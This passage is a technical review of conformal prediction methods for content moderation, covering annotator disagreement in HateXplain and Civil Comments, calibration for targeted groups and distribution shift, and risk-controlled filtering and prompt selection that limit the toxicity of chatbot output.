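*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) measured disagreement in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Merging those two labels into "toxic" would settle these disputes and leave under 30% of the test posts contested, so the amount of disagreement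 depends partly on the labels available.

In most of the hate/offensive disputes, annotators apparently reacted to the same words but drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places, so carelessness does not seem to explain these disputes. Annotators also highlighted the words behind their choices. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the words both highlighted made up at least half of all the words either highlighted.

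A BERT classifier trained on the majority labels correctly classified 80% of the undisputed test posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Training it instead on the share of votes each label received did not help. A conformal system built on such a classifier could easily meet a 90% coverage target overall while covering far less than 90% of the disputed posts.

### Four things a set can cover

There are several alternatives to the majority label. Each guarantee below holds at rate 1 − α, averaged over comments.

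| Target | Calibration data | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The result of each vote | A set that contains the majority's label |
| Random annotator | One label drawn from each comment's annotators | A set that contains a randomly chosen annotator's label |
| Distribution of labels | The share of annotators behind each label | A range that contains those shares |
| Members of a group | Labels from that group only | A set that contains a random member's label |

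Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, developed a method for the random annotator, which they call Monte Carlo conformal prediction:

1. Turn each calibration comment's annotations into probabilities. Six votes out of ten for "toxic" give 0.6 and 0.4.
2. Draw a label at random with these probabilities.
3. Compute the score of the drawn label, and set the threshold from all these scores as usual.

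With one draw per comment, the coverage theorem applies unchanged, but the threshold varies with the random draws. Several draws per comment make the threshold steadier. But the calibration set then contains copies of each comment, so it is no longer exchangeable with the new comment, and the proven coverage falls to 1 − 2α.

The factor of 2 comes from averaging. Each round of draws gives a valid p-value for every label, and the method keeps the labels whose average p-value is above α. An average of p-values is not always a valid p-value, but twice the average is. Coverage in the experiments was still close to 1 − α, so a user who has to set α = 0.05 to guarantee 90% coverage will probably get about 95%, with larger prediction sets. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the factor is unavoidable with averaged p-values and restores the 1 − α guarantee with e-values,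 a different measure of evidence.

Stutz and colleagues tested the method on photographs of skin conditions, with 419 possible diagnoses and frequent disagreement among dermatologists. With a coverage target of 73%, calibration on the top-voted diagnosis covered only 62% of the dermatologists' combined opinion. Monte Carlo calibration with ten draws per case reached 73%, but the average set grew from 2.66 diagnoses to 4.57. Both methods apply a single threshold to the same classifier scores, so calibrating on the voted labels with a stricter target would have produced the same sets, and the individual annotations can be used to determine how strict that target needs to be.

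In HateXplain, one annotator in three dissents on a typical disputed post, so even a perfect predictor of the majority label would match at most 84% of individual annotations. To include a randomly chosen annotator's label 90% of the time, a system would have to return more than one label for at least 19% of posts, however good its classifier.

This guarantee can hold even if the system never covers the four dissenters' labels in the opening example. Suppose annotators agree on 80% of comments and split six to four in favor of "toxic" on the rest. A system that covers every undisputed label and returns only "toxic" for the disputed comments still reaches 80% + 20% × 0.6 = 92% coverage. Calibrating separately on comments with high *predicted* disagreement would help, if the predictions are good.

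### Covering the distribution of labels

*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) describes regions that contain the whole distribution of labels at a chosen rate. With two labels, the distribution is the share of annotators who call a comment toxic, so the region can be an interval, such as 45% to 75%. The disagreement interval in the DistilBERT moderation system is similar, but it treats 60–40 and 40–60 splits as the same.

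An interval like this would suit a platform that removes a comment only when most people find it toxic. But the observed shares are uncertain. If the true share is 60%, the share among ten annotators has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so the interval has to be wide enough to allow for both the model's errors and the sampling error from a small panel.

These methods need several annotations per comment only in the calibration data. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses label distributions only for calibration and suggests that tens to a few hundred examples often suffice. With 100 examples and α = 0.1, though, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is still about three percentage points.

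### When the targeted group is outvoted

The people a comment attacks may be a small minority of its annotators. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, addressed this problem before most of the conformal work on toxicity. Their system predicts which group a text targets and how members of that group would rate it on a five-point scale. Its predictions of the group's mean rating were off by 0.59 points on average, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who the annotators were. It identified the target groups exactly in 58 of 100 hand-labelled examples. Fleisig and colleagues warn that predicted opinions are no substitute for recruiting annotators from these groups.

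Their method offers no coverage guarantee, but the same problem arises with methods that do. If a group supplies 5% of the annotations, a system can miss every label from that group and still cover a random annotator's label 90% of the time. A team could prevent this by calibrating on labels from the group's members, which guarantees coverage of a random member's label.

The same comment may then get the set {toxic} for the targeted group and {non-toxic} for everyone else. Combining the two sets keeps both guarantees and sends the comment to a moderator. But calibration can't determine whose view should prevail, so the platform needs a policy for that.

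### Choosing a score: the Civil Comments audit

A conformal system also needs a score that picks out the right comments for review. Yadav's October 2026 audit of Civil Comments showed that a model's confidence may be a poor guide to which comments divide annotators. The audit also measured this by AUROC, which here is the probability that a comment from the most disputed quarter gets a higher uncertainty score than one from the rest. The commercial model's confidence scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and the measure based on six narrower questions scored 0.75.

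The 0.46 figure may not apply widely, because Yadav oversampled contested comments. On 435 comments that several models scored, the same model reached 0.56. A version of Detoxify trained on Civil Comments reached 0.77.

The ranking reversed when the goal was to reduce mistakes weighted by severity. Sending the model's least confident comments to review achieved about a third of the possible improvement over random selection, while the six-question measure achieved almost none. Yadav attributes this largely to a coincidence. If missing a toxic comment is five times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one, removal is the better choice once the probability of toxicity exceeds 1/6. The model overestimates toxicity, so when it gives a comment a 50% probability, only about 24% of annotators call it toxic. Its least confident comments therefore happened to lie near the 1/6 threshold. After Yadav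 corrected the probabilities, choosing the comments closest to 50% was worse than choosing at random.

The audit did not use conformal prediction, but its results bear on the choice of score. When each label has its own threshold, the comments whose prediction sets contain both labels have toxicity probabilities within a band. Calibration determines where that band lies, and it need not be centred on 50%. Correcting the probabilities first does not change which comments fall in the band, as long as the comments stay in the same order. The score's usefulness therefore depends on whether that order groups together the comments that need review. For this model, a band of middling probabilities would include some serious errors but would be a poor way to find disputed comments. A team looking for disputed comments should calibrate a different score, such as the predicted share of annotators who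 would call the comment toxic.

### A bias measure without a threshold

Urbinati and colleagues describe their study of hate-speech models as conformal prediction, but they never calibrate a threshold. They tested eight fine-tuned classifiers and three larger language models on two datasets, SBIC and CREHate. They compared four groups of annotators: white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. Their score is the Brier score,

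b = (1/K) Σ_y (o_y − p_y)²,

where K is the number of labels, p_y is the model's probability for label y, and o_y is 1 for the label an annotator chose and 0 for the others. They subtract the score for the majority label from the score for each annotator's label. Their formulas contain no error level or calibration set.

Their main measure, uncertainty divergence, also uses less of the model's uncertainty than its name suggests. With two labels, the difference is zero whenever the annotator agrees with the majority. Otherwise it is 2p − 1, where p is the model's probability for the majority label. The measure counts only how many differences are negative, zero or positive, so probabilities of 51% and 99% have the same effect. The share of zeros depends only on the annotators. A second measure uses the sizes of the differences as well, grouping annotators by the full spread of their differences.

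On SBIC, both non-white groups diverged more from the overall pattern than both white groups for ten of the eleven models. But on CREHate, non-white men diverged least for ten of the eleven. The remaining model's CREHate results match another model's SBIC results digit for digit, which looks like a copying error. The study is a reason to look for bias against particular annotators, but it is weak evidence about which groups the models work worst for.

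In a follow-up, Lai and colleagues mention a calibration set but again give no threshold. They add a useful check, the share of predictions that match none of the labels a text's annotators gave. Such a prediction is wrong whichever annotator's label a prediction set is meant to cover. The larger models made these predictions with more confidence.

Urbinati and colleagues also write that conformal estimates "remain valid even when the underlying data distribution changes". This is false for the standard method, because the coverage theorem requires exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for changed data, but the user must know how much more or less likely each pair of text and label has become. The mistake does not affect the bias measurements, but platform operators who believed the claim might never recalibrate.

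### Coverage for comments about different groups

Coverage can also differ depending on which identity a comment mentions. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, tested this with DistilBERT on Civil Comments. They formed 16 groups by pairing each of eight identities with each of the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic". Toxicity was one of the study's two test cases, and few other conformal experiments have covered it.

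The groups overlap, because one comment can mention both a religion and a sexual orientation. Mondrian calibration would need a separate group for every combination, or up to 2⁸ × 2 = 512 groups. The Kandinsky method instead gives each group G a number β_G and adds up the numbers for the groups that apply:

q(x, y) = Σ_G β_G · 1[(x, y) belongs to G]

A label enters the set if its score is at or below q(x, y). The method chooses the 16 numbers together so that about 90% of the calibration scores in each group are at or below their thresholds. In this experiment, the system did not receive the identities mentioned in a new comment, so a small model used the classifier's output and the candidate label to estimate the probability that the comment mentioned each identity.

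With an average of 250 calibration comments per group, ordinary class-conditional calibration came closest to the target across the groups. Above about 500, the Kandinsky method did better, and it was most accurate for groups with more than 2,000.

Those numbers are hard to reach for rare groups. If 8% of comments are toxic and 2% of those mention a particular religion, a platform has to label about 62,500 random comments to find 100 examples, and 1.25 million to find 2,000. A keyword search would find them faster, but it would miss attacks that avoid the usual words, and the classifier probably handles those attacks worst.

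### New slang and new platforms

Suppose 8% of comments are toxic and a system covers 90% of each class. A new insult then spreads until it appears in 30% of toxic comments, and the classifier always treats it as a harmless word. Coverage of toxic comments falls to 63%, but overall coverage only falls to 87.8%. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives a bound under which coverage cannot fall by more than the share of the data that has changed. The new comments are 2.4% of the traffic, so the bound limits the fall in overall coverage to 2.4 percentage points, but that limit doesn't apply to toxic comments alone.

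A change in the mix of sources is easier to handle. Suppose a single threshold covers 94% of news comments and 78% of gaming comments. Coverage is 90% when three-quarters of the comments are about news, but falls to 82% when three-quarters are about gaming. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this kind of failure, and *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) corrects it by weighting the calibration examples from each source to match the new mix. The platform can measure that mix by counting comments from each source, without labelling them.

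Weights can't correct for the new insult, because no calibration comment contains it. They also fail if a word changes meaning, for example when a group reclaims a slur. The texts may look the same as before while people label them differently, so only new labels would reveal the change.

The toxicity experiments offer little evidence of how large these losses are in practice, because Villate-Castillo's team, Örnbratt, and Bairaktari and colleagues each tested on comments from the same dataset they used for calibration. The closest conformal evidence comes from the phishing filter, whose false-alarm rate was twice the limit when it was tested on a different collection of emails.

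Yadav tested the commercial model on 7,599 posts from another platform, labelled for hate speech instead of toxicity. The model still ranked hateful posts above others 81% of the time, but its probabilities remained far too high. The six-question measure of disagreement fell from 0.75 to 0.52, close to chance, which Yadav attributes to the change from toxicity to hate speech. A threshold depends on the level of the scores as well as their order, so an old threshold may fail on a new platform even if the model ranks posts well there.

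In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) try to avoid collecting new labels by having the classifier label the new data itself. In tests on images, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. The method seems poorly suited to new slang, because a classifier that mistakes an insult for a harmless word would label those comments "non-toxic" and then use the wrong labels for calibration.

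A platform can check its coverage by having people label a random sample of recent comments. At an 8% toxicity rate, 1,250 comments would contain about 100 toxic ones, enough to tell 63% coverage from 90%. The sample has to include comments that the system cleared automatically. Moderators' ordinary decisions can't replace this sample, because a comment may never reach a moderator if the classifier treats an insult in it as a harmless word.

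## Limiting the toxicity of generated text

A chatbot can write toxic text as well as receive it. Methods that limit the toxic text it writes apply their guarantee to the scores that an existing classifier, usually Detoxify, gives the chatbot's replies.

### Why the average is the wrong target

Most replies are harmless, so a low average toxicity score can hide a few very toxic ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while most scored close to zero. Newer models are safer. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes running two models 100 times each on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings for a model to complete. Most prompts were very unlikely to produce toxic text, but some still did. Standard training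 on human feedback also optimizes average performance, and Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Expectations* that this leaves rare harmful outputs insufficiently controlled. They retrain the model to address this, while the methods below leave it unchanged.

Two measures from finance describe the worst replies. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a high quantile of the scores, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average score beyond that quantile:

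VaR_β = the smallest score s for which P(score ≤ s) ≥ β

CVaR_β = (1/(1−β)) ∫_β^1 VaR_p dp

With ten replies and β = 0.8, VaR is the eighth-lowest score and CVaR is the average of the two highest. The table compares two invented chatbots.

| Chatbot | Scores of ten replies | Average | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.155 |
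| B | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The averages are equal, and VaR even makes chatbot B look safer, because it doesn't measure how toxic the replies beyond the quantile are. Only CVaR reflects the reply that scored 0.90.

Ordinary conformal risk control limits the average loss over all replies. It cannot directly limit CVaR, the average loss over the worst replies, because whether a reply is among the worst depends on the scores of all the others.

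### Choosing a system prompt

An operator can make a chatbot less toxic by changing its system prompt, the instruction that precedes every user's message. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, give a way to choose one:

1. Write several candidate system prompts.
2. Have the model answer the same sample of user queries under each candidate, and score every reply.
3. For each candidate, compute an upper bound on the chosen risk measure, with a correction for the number of candidates.
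4. Keep the candidates whose bound is within the limit α.
5. Among these, pick the one with the most helpful replies.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, every candidate kept in step 4 meets the limit, so step 5 can reuse the same data. When the risk measure is a plain average, the bound comes from learn-then-test. For VaR and CVaR, the method first bounds the whole quantile curve and then calculates the measure from that bound. If no candidate passes, the operator has to improve the model or accept a looser limit.

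Zollo and colleagues tested 20 system prompts on Flan-T5-XXL (11.3 billion parameters), using 3,500 queries from a dataset for training helpful and harmless chatbots. Detoxify scored toxicity, and a second model scored helpfulness. The researchers required a VaR of at most 0.05 at β = 0.925, with 95% confidence. The most helpful prompt exceeded this limit on separate test queries, while the prompt their method chose met it.

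The two prompts differ by only a few words. One is an instruction to be accurate and friendly, the other to be positive and kind. With the first, the reply at the 92.5% quantile was advice to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. With the second, the model refused the same request. This single query is only an illustration, and Detoxify is an odd choice for measuring this danger because it was trained on abusive comments and may well give a low score to harmful advice in polite words.

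This limit is also weaker than it sounds. A VaR of 0.05 at β = 0.925 means that at least 92.5% of replies score 0.05 or less, so up to 75,000 in a million could score higher, by any amount. A simple binomial test could enforce the same limit. With the 5% risk divided among 20 prompts, a candidate would pass if no more than about 6% of its 3,500 replies scored above 0.05. The more elaborate bound is worth using mainly for CVaR, or when an operator wants several measures from the same data.

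Hostile users send different queries from ordinary users, so Zollo and colleagues reused scored replies to ordinary queries, favouring queries that resembled those in a collection of deliberate attacks. They bounded the median toxicity under attack at 0.0154, and the measured value was 0.0008. Without favouring those queries, the bound was slightly below the measured value. The corrected bound held, but it was almost 19 times the measured value, and a bound on the median does not limit the toxicity of the worst replies. If the scorer is a program, the operator can simply score the replies to the attacks, so the method makes more sense when people do the scoring and it is expensive.

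### Filtering the replies

Another option is to generate several replies and discard those that look toxic. A program has to do the filtering, because people cannot rate every reply before a user sees it, but the program's scores may not match people's opinions. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use human ratings to decide where the program's cut-off should be:

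1. Sample a set of replies to each calibration prompt.
2. Get a machine score and a human rating for every reply.
3. For each possible cut-off λ, keep the replies whose machine score is below λ, and record the worst human rating among them. If no reply is left, record zero.
4. Compute the CVaR of these worst ratings across all prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
5. Choose the highest λ for which this total is at most α, both at λ and at every lower cut-off.

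The method thus bounds the worst human rating among all the accepted replies to a prompt. The system can therefore choose any of them, such as the most informative, without breaking the limit. Bounding the worst rating also makes the method cautious, since the user sees only one reply.

For 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 σ̂/√n, where n is the number of prompts and

σ̂ = SD(max(r, VaR_β)) / (1 − β).

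Here r is the worst rating for a prompt. Suppose β = 0.9, and the ratings in the worst tenth exceed VaR by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 6,000 prompts the margin is about 0.01, so meeting a limit of 0.25 requires a measured CVaR of 0.24 or less. With 600 prompts the margin is 0.03. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so the guarantee is exact only with unlimited data, although 6,000 prompts should be plenty at this β.

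The experiment used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 40 replies per prompt from LLaMA 2 7B. Chen and colleagues removed low-quality replies and those too similar to others, keeping at most 32 per prompt. They calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, with limits on CVaR from 0.15 to 0.35 and β at 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. The measured CVaR stayed within the limit in every setting. Two older bounds also met the limits but were stricter than necessary, especially at high β.

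### What filtering costs

Stricter cut-offs reject more replies, so the model has to generate more of them. If it keeps sampling until one passes, the expected number of samples per prompt is

Cost = E_x[1 / P(machine score < λ̂ | x)],

where x is the prompt and λ̂ is the chosen cut-off. A few difficult prompts can dominate this average. If 90% of prompts always produce an acceptable reply and the other 10% do so one time in 20, the cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 samples per prompt. The cost fell as the machine scores agreed better with the ratings, over rank correlations from 0.57 to 0.78. A poor scorer can therefore still meet the limit, but at a higher price.

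The cost formula does not quite match the guarantee. During calibration, a prompt with no acceptable reply counts as a refusal and gets a rating of zero. A system that keeps sampling will eventually answer that prompt, and the answer may be toxic in a way the machine scorer does not detect. To stay within the guarantee, the system would have to apply the same quality filters as in calibration and refuse if it found no acceptable reply within the same number of samples.

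Very rare toxicity is harder to limit. Suppose a newer model writes one reply in 10,000 that scores 0.90, while all the others score 0.01. CVaR at β = 0.9 is then only 0.011, because nearly all of the worst tenth is harmless. An operator who cares about that one reply would need a β close to 0.9999, and 6,000 calibration prompts would probably not produce even one such reply.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, address rare toxicity by predicting how many replies a prompt will yield before a toxic one appears. If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of being toxic, there is a 90% chance that the first 105 are all harmless. Their method produces a lower bound on the number of replies before a toxic one, and this bound holds for about 90% of prompts. It decides in advance how many replies to sample for each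 calibration prompt, so that a limited sampling budget goes to the most informative prompts. In a test with about 30 million replies from Llama 3.2 1B, coverage was close to the target. But the guarantee is marginal, so an operator cannot pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold.

### Adjusting the cut-off during use

All of these guarantees assume that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences, so a cut-off calibrated on it may not suit questions to a chatbot, let alone attempts to provoke one. In a follow-up, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop this assumption and change the cut-off after every round:

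λ_{t+1} = λ_t − γ(ℓ_t − α), with ℓ_t = c_t + max(0, R_t − c_t)/(1 − β)

R_t is the worst rating among the accepted replies in round t, c_t is a running estimate of VaR, and γ sets the size of the steps. The experiment used α = 0.1, β = 0.85 and γ = 0.05. If c_t is 0.05 and a reply with a rating of 0.50 is accepted, ℓ_t is 3.05 and the cut-off falls by about 0.15. A harmless reply with a rating of zero raises the cut-off by only 0.0025, so it takes 59 harmless rounds to reverse that drop.

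After T rounds, the CVaR of the whole sequence of ratings then exceeds α by at most a constant divided by √T, whatever prompts arrive. But the constant is so large that, with these settings, the published bounds guarantee a CVaR within 0.05 of the target only after more than 90,000 rounds. The bound can also hold when the generated text is toxic for a week, if the sequence is long and the rest of it is harmless.

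In practice, convergence was much faster. Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on a steady stream of replies and two streams that became more toxic over time, one in sudden jumps. CVaR stayed close to the target in all three. A fixed cut-off, calibrated on 1,000 samples, kept CVaR well below the target and rejected more replies than necessary. The test therefore shows that the adaptive method filters less, but it includes no case where a fixed cut-off let too much through. The adaptive method also needs a rating after each round, which would be slow and expensive if people had to provide it.

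### Trading helpfulness against harm

The safest reply is often a refusal, which may not help the user. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets the operator decide how much safety to give up. A primary model scores a set of possible replies for helpfulness, and the system keeps those that score within λ of the best. If only one is left, the system uses it. Otherwise a guardian, which may be a person or a more cautious model, picks the safest. Conformal risk control sets λ so that the average loss of safety is at most α.

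They tested this on 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with two replies per prompt and severity labels from 0 to 3. They chose only prompts where annotators had judged one reply more helpful and the other safer. GPT-4.1 was the primary model. The guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity label. Excess severity is the difference in severity between the chosen reply and the safer one.

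| Limit α | Average excess severity | Chose the more helpful reply | Prompts sent to the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone | 0.676 | 51.9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.482 | 44.3% | 35.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 0 | 15.6% | 100% |

Average severity stayed within every limit, and the system did better than sending prompts to the guardian at random. However, GPT-4.1 chose the more helpful reply only about half the time, no better than chance, so these cases are a poor test of how much helpfulness the method can preserve. The guardian's 15.6% is also surprising, since the more helpful reply was never supposed to be the safer one. The annotators' choice of the safer reply probably did not always match the severity labels.

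If the guardian were a person, strict limits would be expensive, because that person would have to handle 92% of these prompts at α = 0.1. The limit applies to an average, so α = 0.3 would still allow one reply in ten to be three levels more severe than the alternative. Overman and Bayati tested only choices between existing replies, and applying the method to free text would need a different measure of loss.

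### Would people agree with the scores?

None of these studies checked its limit against new human ratings. Conformal arbitrage comes closest, but it used existing labels for existing replies. In both studies by Chen and colleagues, the "human" ratings came from the original Detoxify, and the "machine" scores came from a version retrained on only the most and least toxic comments. These experiments show that the method can correct one scorer to match another, but not that it can match people, who may object to things that both versions miss.

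Filtering removes the toxic replies that a scorer detects and leaves those it misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are toxic and the scorer gives high scores to 16 of them. After filtering, the other four remain. If the same scorer then measures the result, these four look harmless. The main advantage of the two-score design is that human ratings in calibration would reveal the problem. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes a way to verify the risk of toxic output without sampling, states the same limitation. Its guarantee does not cover replies that Detoxify misclassifies.

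Cost is the obvious reason for using a substitute for human ratings. Calibrating on 6,000 prompts with up to 32 replies each could require 192,000 ratings, and more if several people rate each reply. Davidov and colleagues call human annotation infeasible at their scale and leave a comparison with human labels to future work. *QuEst* (2025) reduces the cost by combining a few expensive scores with many cheap ones to estimate measures such as CVaR. But in its toxicity test, the expensive scores came from a larger language model, not from people.

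Human ratings would also raise the problem of annotator disagreement. If a rating is the average of ten opinions, a reply that two people find extremely toxic and eight find harmless scores only 0.2, and a limit on CVaR may let it through.

A check after calibration would need far fewer ratings. People could rate a random sample of the replies that the system shows to users. If they rated none of 1,000 replies as toxic, the exact binomial bound would put the true share of toxic replies at 0.3% or less with 95% confidence, for prompts like those in the sample.
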